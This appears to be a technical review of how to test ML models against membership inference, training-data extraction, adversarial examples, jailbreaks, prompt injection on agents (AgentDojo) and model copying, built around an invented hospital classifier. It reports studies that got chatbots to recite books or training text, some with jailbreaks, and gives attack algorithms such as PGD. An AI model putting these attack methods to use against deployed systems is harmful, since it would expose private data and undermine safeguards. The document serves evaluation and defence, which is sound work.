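| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 49,950 | 4% |

Most evaluations use equal numbers of members and non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez argue that it is more realistic for members to make up 10% or less, because training sets usually contain a small part of a population. They also object to choosing the threshold from the target model's scores for known members, which an outside attacker can't do. When they set the threshold from shadow models alone, the false-positive rate missed its intended value, and LiRA's positive predictions often went from nearly always right to much less reliable.

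An attacker can make fewer false accusations by demanding stronger evidence of membership. On CIFAR-10, LiRA still found 2.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. If one candidate in a thousand were a member, about 69% of the attack's accusations would be correct at that rate, compared with 8% at a rate of 0.1%. The 69% is very uncertain because Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 non-members and ran the attack ten times, so a rate of 0.001% corresponds to only two or three false accusations in total.

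The attacker may also know something that narrows the candidates. A person's chance of being in the hospital's training set is tiny if the attacker knows only that they live in the same country, but may be one half if they had a chest X-ray at the hospital while it was collecting data. It therefore makes sense for the hospital to state its claim in terms of true-positive and false-positive rates, which don't depend on who the candidates are. An attack that finds 4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate refutes the claim in every row of the table, though the harm the attacker can do with the result differs from row to row.

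### Membership inference on language models

Large language models are so expensive to train that researchers usually attacked them without shadow models. These attacks often did no better than guessing, except in misleading tests where the non-members were collected later than the members. It was therefore unclear whether language models reveal little about membership or the attacks were too weak.

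In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with the same design as GPT-2 and between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The training data came from C4, a public collection of web text. For each attack, they took a pool of up to 100 million passages, trained 128 shadow models on random halves of it, and ran LiRA. They chose LiRA because it worked better than RMIA in this setting.

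In the main experiment, each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing power. It saw each passage once. The AUC never reached 0.7:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
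| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

More shadow models would probably not have helped much, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. The true figures may even be lower, because Hayes and colleagues drew all training sets from one fixed pool, as in the design that Jälkö and colleagues criticise.

At this scale, leakage did not follow simple rules about the size of the model or its training set. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar leakage from every model because they increased the amount of data in step with the number of parameters, but the AUC rose and fell irregularly. When they instead trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million passages, larger models leaked more. Training on less data did not always increase leakage. For the model with 140 million parameters, the AUC was highest, at 0.753, with about a million passages and lower with far fewer or far more.

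Repeating training data increased leakage more clearly. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack had an AUC of 0.620 when the model was trained once on all the data, and 0.744 when it was trained twice on half the data. Over ten passes, the AUC against the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. But at the lowest false-positive rates, the attack sometimes found fewer members after the later passes, so these AUCs don't show that members became easier to identify with confidence.

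The attack's most confident guesses were not very reliable either. Half the passages in the pool were members, and of the 1,000 that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were. If only one passage in a thousand had been a member, guesses based on equally strong evidence would have been right about 0.25% of the time. For many passages, the guess could change with the random order of the training data. Longer passages and those the model saw late in training were easier to identify.

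These results make it unlikely that an outsider could use membership inference to tell whether a typical passage was in the general training data of a commercial language model, which is much larger and which the outsider can't retrain. They are less reassuring for a developer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller collection). A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' letters may train it on each letter several times, so it should run the test itself.

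### Getting the training data out

*SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes membership inference as a decision problem and extraction as a search problem. There are far too many possible X-rays to test each one for membership, so some methods start with an arbitrary image and adjust its pixels until the classifier is confident that it belongs to a chosen class. The paper reports criticism that these methods recover only a representative image for each class. For the invented hospital's classifier, they might produce an image that looks like pneumonia in general without matching any patient's X-ray.

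A language model makes the search much easier, because its ordinary output is text of the kind it trained on. A tester who has the training data can check whether the model has memorised a passage by giving it the first 50 tokens and seeing whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The result depends on how the tester picks each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same output every time.

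One greedy completion can miss text that the model reveals easily. Suppose a model is certain of every token in a passage except one, where it gives the true token a probability of 40% and a wrong token 50%. Greedy decoding will never reproduce the passage, but a user who lets the program choose tokens at random, according to their probabilities, will get it in 40% of attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then $n$ attempts succeed at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. To succeed with probability $p$, the user therefore needs

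$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

With $q=0.4$ and $p=0.9$, five attempts are enough. Reporting $n$ and $p$ instead of a yes or no also connects the result to the attacker's query budget.

Hayes and colleagues used this measure to test whether the passages most exposed to membership inference were also easy to extract. Of the 713 training passages that LiRA had correctly rated most likely to be members, the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, or about one success per 100,000 attempts. So a model can behave slightly differently on a passage it trained on and still be very unlikely to write it out.

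### Chatbots and books

Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted gigabytes of training data from several much larger models, as Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) recount in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. ChatGPT at first seemed to leak very little, because its developer had trained it to hold conversations instead of continuing documents. Nasr and colleagues found a kind of input that made it stop responding conversationally. They then recovered more than 10,000 different passages, nearly all of which an ordinary test of the chatbot would have missed. The queries cost about 200 dollars, and the researchers confirmed the passages by searching a very large collection of web text.

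Later studies looked at whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) measured how likely models with published parameters were to continue passages word for word. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but an average over all the books would have hidden the fact that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

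*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) then tested commercial systems, which have filters and safety training. Without a jailbreak, the researchers recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after a jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue. The researchers used different settings for each system, so the figures don't rank the systems fairly, and newer systems have since replaced all four. The results do show that a model's usual refusal to recite a book is poor evidence that it can't.

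Famous novels are an extreme case, since copies and quotations of them appear all over the internet. Private records are more likely to appear only once. Al Sahili and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1,000 passages that each appeared only once in its training data. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens, generated 20 continuations, and picked the one that seemed most likely to be genuine. With the best method of generating continuations, the pick was exactly right for 50.7% of the passages. This shows that a passage can be extracted even if it appears only once in the training data. It doesn't show that the model had memorised half of its training data, because the passages came from a benchmark made for an extraction contest.

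They mainly asked whether membership inference helps an attacker choose among the continuations. They compared about a dozen scoring methods with the simplest one, which picks the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability. A couple of methods did slightly better, most did about the same, and two did consistently worse. The method of generating continuations made a much larger difference, with success rates ranging from 38.8% to 50.7%. None of the scoring methods used shadow models, so LiRA might do better, but the results of Hayes and colleagues give little reason to expect it. An attacker with limited resources would gain more from generating better continuations than from improving how they are ranked.

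### How worried to be

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), Josep Domingo-Ferrer, a computer scientist who works on database privacy, argues that researchers and regulators overestimate these attacks. He imagines an attacker, Alice, who wants to know whether her neighbour Neil is in a training set. Alice knows Neil's age, job and postcode, and finds someone in the training set with the same details. Unless the set covers the whole population, that person could be somebody else, so Neil can plausibly deny being in it. If it does cover the whole population, Alice learns nothing from knowing that he is in it. She also can't learn his income if several people in it share his details but have different incomes.

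He also doubts that the attacks work well outside the laboratory. He cites a review he co-wrote, in which none of the membership attacks succeeded reliably and with reasonable resources against an accurate model that wasn't overfitted (one that doesn't do much better on its training data than on new data). Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *SoK: Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought*, likewise found that attacks on models that generalise well have serious practical limitations.

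Domingo-Ferrer's objections to extraction are that guessing a record with 64 or more bits of information takes too long, and that an attacker who does reconstruct something cannot tell whether it is real. He concludes that differential privacy, which can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more, may often be unnecessary. He also concludes that European regulators are wrong to treat releasing a model as comparable to releasing its training data.

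The argument about Neil holds when the attacker knows only a few facts about him, but in the usual membership game the attacker has the complete record. Two people can share an age, a job and a postcode, but they won't have the same chest X-ray. Someone who holds Neil's X-ray and gets a reliable positive result has learned that the hospital trained on Neil's data, even if it left out most other patients. The attacker doesn't need to be certain, because an insurer who is 98% sure that a person took part in a study of a serious disease can do harm. Domingo-Ferrer himself accepts that membership reveals a diagnosis if everyone in the training set has the disease.

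Domingo-Ferrer's objections to extraction are weak for language models. A passage of 50 tokens usually contains far more than 64 bits of information, yet models have reproduced many such passages, because the attacker generates likely text with the model instead of trying every possibility. Confirming the result can also be easy. Nasr and colleagues found their passages on the web, a publisher can compare the output with its own book, and a stranger who extracts a phone number can call it. Domingo-Ferrer's objections are stronger for images extracted from a classifier, because a convincing X-ray could be made up and the attacker may have nothing to compare it with.

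The evidence on membership inference against well-trained classifiers is mixed. Carlini and colleagues used standard methods to reduce overfitting, but LiRA still identified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer reply that such models are still far too confident in their predictions on training data. When they combined several of these methods more thoroughly, LiRA became much weaker and the models remained accurate. Starting from a model pretrained on a large general dataset reduced leakage further and improved accuracy. Careful training may therefore be enough to protect an ordinary patient in the invented hospital's data. But these results are averages, and some patients may be far more exposed.

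The two sides also interpret the attacks' instability differently. Repeating LiRA with newly trained models flags a noticeably different set of records at very low false-positive rates. To Jebreel and Sánchez, this means that an attacker can't be very confident that any one flagged record is a member. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, see a danger for the defender, because one attack may expose a record that another misses. By combining several attacks and repeated runs on CIFAR-10, they found five times as many members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% as the best single attack did. These readings can both be right, since the first concerns the attacker and the second the defender. The second matters more to the hospital, which has to show that no attack within its stated limits succeeds. It should repeat its attacks, combine their results,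 and then measure the false-positive rate of the combination, because the combined results include the false positives from every attack.

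## Testing whether inputs can manipulate a model

The invented hospital claims that its classifier will get at least 80% of test X-rays right even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 4/255. To test this, someone has to look for the permitted change to each X-ray that raises the loss the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $\delta$ is again a change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so every practical attack is an approximate search.

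### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a simple linear classifier multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then lowers the score by only 0.0003, but together they lower it by

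$$10{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.03=3.$$

If the score is the logarithm of the odds of pneumonia, lowering it by 3 reduces the probability from 0.91 to 0.33. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03. With weights of this size, the shift from crafted changes grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the shift from random changes grows only with its square root, so the attacker's advantage over random noise is greater in larger images.

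*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that deep networks misclassify adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. Its attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

This explanation of why the attack works may be wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave between an image and its altered version. The networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary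 network confidently calls cats vary in about 3,060 independent directions, while real photographs of cats vary in about 20. A set that large passes close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Among 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, but this correlation doesn't show that shrinking the sets would make a network robust. A tester can leave the question open, because the attacks work whichever explanation is right.

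### Projected gradient descent

One large step can go wrong because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Add a random change of at most $\varepsilon$ to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step size $\alpha$, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
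4. If a pixel has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection. Keep every pixel within the valid brightness range as well.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model gives a wrong label or the planned number of steps runs out.
6. If the attack has failed, restart it from another random change. The model passes on this image only if every restart fails.

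In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta^t,y)\big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 100 out of 255 and the limit is 4, the attack may move it anywhere between 96 and 104. A step from 104 to 105 ends back at 104.

A badly chosen setting can make the attack fail against a weak model. Ten steps of 0.1/255 can't move a pixel more than 1/255 from its starting value, which leaves most of the permitted range unexplored. Very large steps make pixels jump back and forth between their limits. The tester should plot the loss after each step and check that it has levelled off before stopping.

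Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to attack models and to defend them. Their defence, adversarial training, replaces each training image with the version that PGD finds, so that the model learns to classify images under attack. They then tested the defended CIFAR-10 model with changes of up to 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
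|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Restarts mattered more on handwritten digits. An attack with 40 steps from one starting point left accuracy at 93.2%. Using 20 starting points lowered it to 90.4%, and also increasing the steps from each point to 100 lowered it to 89.3%.

When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around the same image, the runs ended at different images but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own model, since its accuracy was later measured at 44.0% on the strongest standard test.

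One-step attacks are much less reliable. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that tested only a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, and reported 70% accuracy under changes of up to 0.7 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. That can't be the true robust accuracy, because an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square.

### AutoAttack as a minimum test

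PGD leaves several choices to the tester, who is often also the person who designed the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices by combining four attacks with fixed settings, under the name AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.
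- Auto-PGD with a different loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- Square Attack uses only the model's scores. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The second loss is for very confident models, whose gradients can vanish, as they did in the early attack on PDF detectors. Croce and Hein divide the gap between the scores of the correct class and a wrong class by another gap between the model's scores, so a defence can't weaken this loss by multiplying all its scores by a constant.

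Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with four attacks, counting an image as correctly classified only if all four failed. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Against one defence, the FAB attack found no errors beyond those the model already made, leaving accuracy at 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%, because they succeeded on different images.

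Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Salvatore and colleagues point out that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The model that AutoAttack reduced to 18.5% accuracy fell to 7.4% under Square Attack with 30 restarts. Defenders can also tune against a fixed suite of attacks, and such a suite can't exploit the peculiarities of a new defence.

The invented hospital can't run the standard version unchanged because the second loss uses the third- and fourth-highest scores, and the hospital's classifier has only two classes, pneumonia and no finding. The tester could replace this loss with the plain difference between the two scores, but would have to report the change and check that the gradients don't vanish.

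Researchers with little computing power sometimes shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of the four attacks on a quarter of the test images, and its accuracy figures were about half a percentage point higher than the published ones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran all four attacks on 1,024 images and repeated the test with several values of $\varepsilon$. Repeating the test is worth the extra computation for a claim like the hospital's, since a model that does well at 4/255 may fail at 5/255.

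### How robust the best image classifiers are

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. It lists their accuracy under AutoAttack and, where somebody has found a stronger attack, the lower figure as well. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 table for changes of up to 8/255 included these models:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
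| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| MeanSparse | 93.6% | 73.1% |
| Top-ranked model | 93.7% | 73.7% |

MeanSparse would come first on AutoAttack alone, with 75.3%, but an attack adapted to it brought it down to second place.

The undefended model in the table is smaller than the top model and wasn't trained on the top model's 300 million synthetic images, so the gap of about one percentage point in ordinary accuracy may understate the loss from the defense. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the defended models lost 7.6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at 4/255. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one, but the ImageNet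 comparisons were all exact. The CIFAR-10 gap widens to 12.0 points when Bunzel compares defended models with the best undefended models of any design, but that figure includes improvements in network design unrelated to robustness.

The ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison had an average robust accuracy of 46.7% at a limit of 4/255. The invented hospital claims 80% at the same limit. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a model that chooses between two diagnoses has fewer ways to be wrong than one that chooses among 1,000 kinds of object. Still, the hospital would need good evidence for its claim, and an X-ray classifier without any defence would be very unlikely to reach 80%.

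The top model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and used the trend to predict that, with their method, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Extrapolating that far is speculative, and a better method could change the trend.

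In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people also disagreed with the original label on about 10% of the attacked images. Salvatore and colleagues, however, state that such changes do not fool humans. The difference may come from the model under attack, since Bartoldson and colleagues used a robust one and cite research in which attacks on robust models misled people more often. A tester should therefore show a sample of the altered inputs to people. If radiologists no longer see pneumonia in an altered X-ray, the classifier isn't wrong to change its answer.

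### Attacking without the parameters

The hypothetical hospital's claim concerns an attacker who sees the model's probabilities but not its parameters. A hospital employee can still test the claim with PGD first, because if PGD fails, that is good evidence that an attacker with less access would fail too. If PGD succeeds, the employee has to find out whether an outsider could do the same through the interface.

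One way is to transfer the attack from another model. The attacker trains a substitute, runs PGD on it, and sends the altered images to the target. The choice of substitute matters. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 7-step PGD, a substitute without adversarial training reduced accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%. A separately trained copy with the same defence reduced it to 64.2%, and a direct attack reduced it to 50.0%. The hospital's attacker knows the training code and has 50,000 X-rays, so a fair test must use a substitute trained with the hospital's defence.

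Attacks transferred from another model can help even an attacker who has the target model's parameters. One defence on RobustBench has an accuracy of 71.3% under AutoAttack, but adding images transferred from the model it was built on reduced this to 64.2%.

An attacker can also estimate the gradient from the target's scores. If $s(x)$ is the score for the correct class, two queries show how much pixel $i$ matters:

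$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{s(x+he_i)-s(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ changes only that pixel. An image with 10,000 pixels would need 20,000 queries for every step of PGD, so the hospital's attacker could afford only five steps. Changing many pixels at once in random directions gives a rougher estimate for fewer queries.

Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient, and it is sometimes the strongest attack in the suite. Croce and Hein found that it reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier to 88.6%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it only to 90.6%. It was less effective on the CIFAR-10 model, where it reduced accuracy to 53.1% and the whole suite reduced it to 44.0%. The hospital's attacker may use all 100,000 queries on one X-ray, so the usual 5,000 would not fully test the claim.

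An interface that returns only the predicted class blocks both of these methods, but the attacker can search along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) introduced an efficient version of this search. As *Back in Black* (2021) and *PopSkipJump* (2021) describe it, the attacker starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as the original with a lot of noise added, and gradually moves it closer to the original:

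1. The attacker tries the image halfway between the wrong image and the original, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
2. At the boundary, the attacker adds many small random changes $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and asks for the label each time. Let $\phi_i$ be 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average

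$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i u_i$$

points roughly towards the side where the model is wrong.
3. The attacker takes a step in that direction and searches again along the line back to the original. The new boundary point is usually closer to the original than the last one.

The attack succeeds if it reduces the change to within $\varepsilon$ before the queries run out. Hiding the probabilities therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs without making the model more robust. Random variation in the labels can cause errors in the search, and *PopSkipJump* adapts the search to classifiers that may return different labels for the same image.

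### Why text is harder to test

PGD can make very small changes to an image, such as brightening a pixel by 1/255, but replacing one token of text with another is a large change. The gradient predicts the effect of very small changes, so an automated attack on text can use it to shortlist replacements but then has to try them on the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker who inserts 20 tokens has $10^{100}$ possible insertions, and replacing just one of those tokens gives about two million options. Rando and colleagues describe the existing searches as extremely inefficient and close to trying changes at random.

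The attack also needs an objective to maximise. For an image classifier, this can be the loss on the correct label. For a jailbreak, researchers often maximise the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing to help. This is a poor measure of whether the jailbreak succeeds, because the model may agree and then write nothing useful, or provide the forbidden content without first agreeing.

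Skilled people can avoid both problems because they understand the model's replies and can change their approach. They may build up a conversation over several messages or invent a social situation, while automated searches tend to produce gibberish. This helps explain why people still find the worst inputs more reliably for language models, whereas automated attacks do better on image classifiers. A developer who reports only automated tests of a language model may have left out the strongest attack. A report of manual testing should state how many people took part, how experienced they were, and how long they had.

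Judging the results creates further errors. Many automated judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply is harmless. A strong attack may also confuse the judge, which then records a success as a failure. If a defence filters replies with the same model that judges them, it will get a perfect score however many harmful replies that model misses. The tester should use a different judge and have people check some of the successes and failures it records.

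### Scoring attacks on agents

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is a prompt injection benchmark that places agents in simulated workplaces, banks, travel agencies and chat systems. Each test combines a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account. A program then checks the simulated accounts and messages to determine what the agent did, so no language model has to judge the result.

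AgentDojo reports three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the user wanted and nothing that the attacker wanted.
- The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal.

A low attack success rate means little without the other two measures. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks, and attackers reach their goal in 30% of attacked tasks. Its developer then stops it from reading messages from strangers. The attack success rate falls to 0%, but the agent now completes only 20% of its tasks, because most of them involve such messages. An incompetent agent can also look secure, because it fails at the attacker's task as often as at the user's.

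The benchmark has the same weakness as AutoAttack if testers run only its ready-made attacks, since a developer can train an agent to resist familiar wording. For this reason, it was designed to let testers add new attacks. The simulated tasks are also simpler than managing a real inbox, and a real attacker may pursue goals that the benchmark doesn't include.

Results for commercial models go out of date quickly. Rando and colleagues note that developers often update their models without saying so and patch them against reported attacks. A later test may then show that an attack no longer works, but not whether the model is more robust in general or only resists that attack. A published attack success rate is useful only if it is reported with the model version, the date, the number of attempts allowed per task, and whether the attacker could see the result of one attempt before making the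 next.

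## Testing whether a model can be copied through its interface

The hypothetical hospital's third claim is that no attacker with 100,000 queries can build a model that predicts the same class as the hospital's classifier on more than 95% of new X-rays. This claim concerns fidelity, or agreement with the original. Some attackers only want a copy that performs the task well, while others want one that is functionally identical to the original. A test designed for one of these goals can be misleading about another.

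### Measuring how good a copy is

Suppose the hospital's classifier and a copy of it are each right on 92% of X-rays. If both are wrong on the same 8%, they agree on every X-ray, because there are only two classes and their wrong answers must match. If each is wrong on a different 8%, they agree on only 84%. A competitor could use either copy, but someone studying the hospital's mistakes would need the first.

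| Attacker's goal | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A copy that does the job well | Accuracy on X-rays with the radiologists' labels |
| A copy with the same mistakes | Agreement on new X-rays, and separately on those the original gets wrong |
| A functionally identical copy | Agreement, or the largest difference in output, on inputs of every kind |

Agreement also depends on which inputs are tested. Tramèr and colleagues measured it both on held-out records and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model accepts. After 1,112 queries, their copy of a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters agreed with the original on 98.2% of held-out records but only 94.3% of the uniform inputs. After 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%. For an X-ray classifier, a uniformly drawn input looks like random noise. Agreement on such inputs is weak evidence that a competitor's copy would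 be useful, but disagreement on them would refute a claim that two models are functionally identical.

### Solving for the parameters

Equation solving is the easiest extraction attack to test. Suppose a logistic regression predicts pneumonia from three numbers, each scaled so that 0 is an ordinary value. It has four unknowns, the weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ and the constant $b$, and the attacker sends four queries:

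| Input | Returned probability $p$ | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | $b=-1$ |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | $w_1+b=1$ |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.0 | $w_2+b=-2$ |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_3+b=-0.5$ |

The weights are therefore 2, −1 and 0.5. The attacker can check the result with a fifth query at (1, 1, 1), where the copy predicts a probability of 0.6225. If the original returns something else, it isn't a logistic regression. An input halfway between two earlier ones doesn't help find the weights, because its equation is just the average of theirs.

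Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy two-class models of this kind, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service at the time. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training. A service that recovers its training costs through query fees can therefore lose money if a customer copies the model early.

A decision tree sorts each input into one of its leaves by a series of yes-or-no questions, so it has no smooth formula to solve. Every leaf has its own confidence value, which Tramèr and colleagues used to identify the leaf an input had reached. They changed one feature at a time and searched for the exact threshold at which the input moved to a different leaf. On BigML, a commercial service, they made an exact copy of a 26-leaf tree using 1,150 queries.

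The test should include everything the interface returns. Some services explain a prediction by showing how much each input feature affected it, and this explanation may be the gradient itself. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. For a linear model, a single gradient reveals every weight. In one of the studies, a copy of a digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. If the hospital in the example added a heat map to each diagnosis to help doctors, it would have to test the copying claim again.

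### Finding neurons from bends in the output

Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear function. When a neuron switches, the slope of the output changes suddenly. An attacker who sees the model's precise scores can query it at points along a line through the input space and find where these changes occur.

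At a bend $X$, one neuron's sum is exactly zero. To find the weights $w$ of a neuron in the first layer, the attacker measures how sharply the output $f$ bends in a direction $\Delta$:

$$\frac{f(X+\epsilon\Delta)+f(X-\epsilon\Delta)-2f(X)}{\epsilon}=g\,|w\cdot\Delta|$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small step and $g$ is an unknown constant that depends on the later layers. All the other neurons behave linearly near $X$, so their contributions cancel.

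Suppose $w=(2,-1)$ and $g=3$. The attacker measures 6 in the direction (1, 0) and 3 in the direction (0, 1), so the first weight is twice as large as the second in absolute value. In the direction (1, 1) the attacker measures 3. Weights with the same sign would have given 9, so the signs are opposite. The attacker knows that $w$ is a multiple of (2, −1), but not whether the multiple is positive or negative. A neuron that switches on in the opposite direction would bend the output in the same way, because $\max(z,0)=z+\max(-z,0)$ and the linear term $z$ adds no bend.

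After finding the signs in a separate step, the attacker can compute the first layer's output for any input. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker then peels off this layer and treats the next one as the first.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) extended this attack to networks of any depth, but recovering the signs was the main obstacle. For most networks, its method had to search through combinations of signs, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron. Its largest network had 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 parameters. In 2024 other researchers found a fast way to recover the signs and demonstrated it on a network with 1.25 million parameters, but they relied on the 2020 method for the rest of the extraction. According to *Navigating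 the Deep* (2025), that method worked in practice only on very shallow networks. The 2025 paper fixes several of the method's failures and presents the first complete extraction whose running time doesn't grow exponentially.

### Recovering a network from labels alone

If the interface returns only the predicted class, the attacker can't see how the score changes but can still find where the label changes. In the three-feature example, the label changes at 0.5 along the first axis, −1 along the second and 2 along the third. Finding each point to within about a millionth of the search range takes 20 queries, so the attack needs about 60 queries instead of four. These points determine the weights only up to a common positive factor, so the copy gives the same labels as the original but may give different probabilities.

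In a ReLU network, the decision boundary is made of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches. The attacker follows the boundary until it changes direction and uses these corners in place of the bends in the score. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, carried out the first such attack and reported recovering 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. The networks were small despite the parameter count, with at most four hidden neurons each. A neuron in the first layer has a weight for every input, so a network with large inputs can have many parameters but few neurons.

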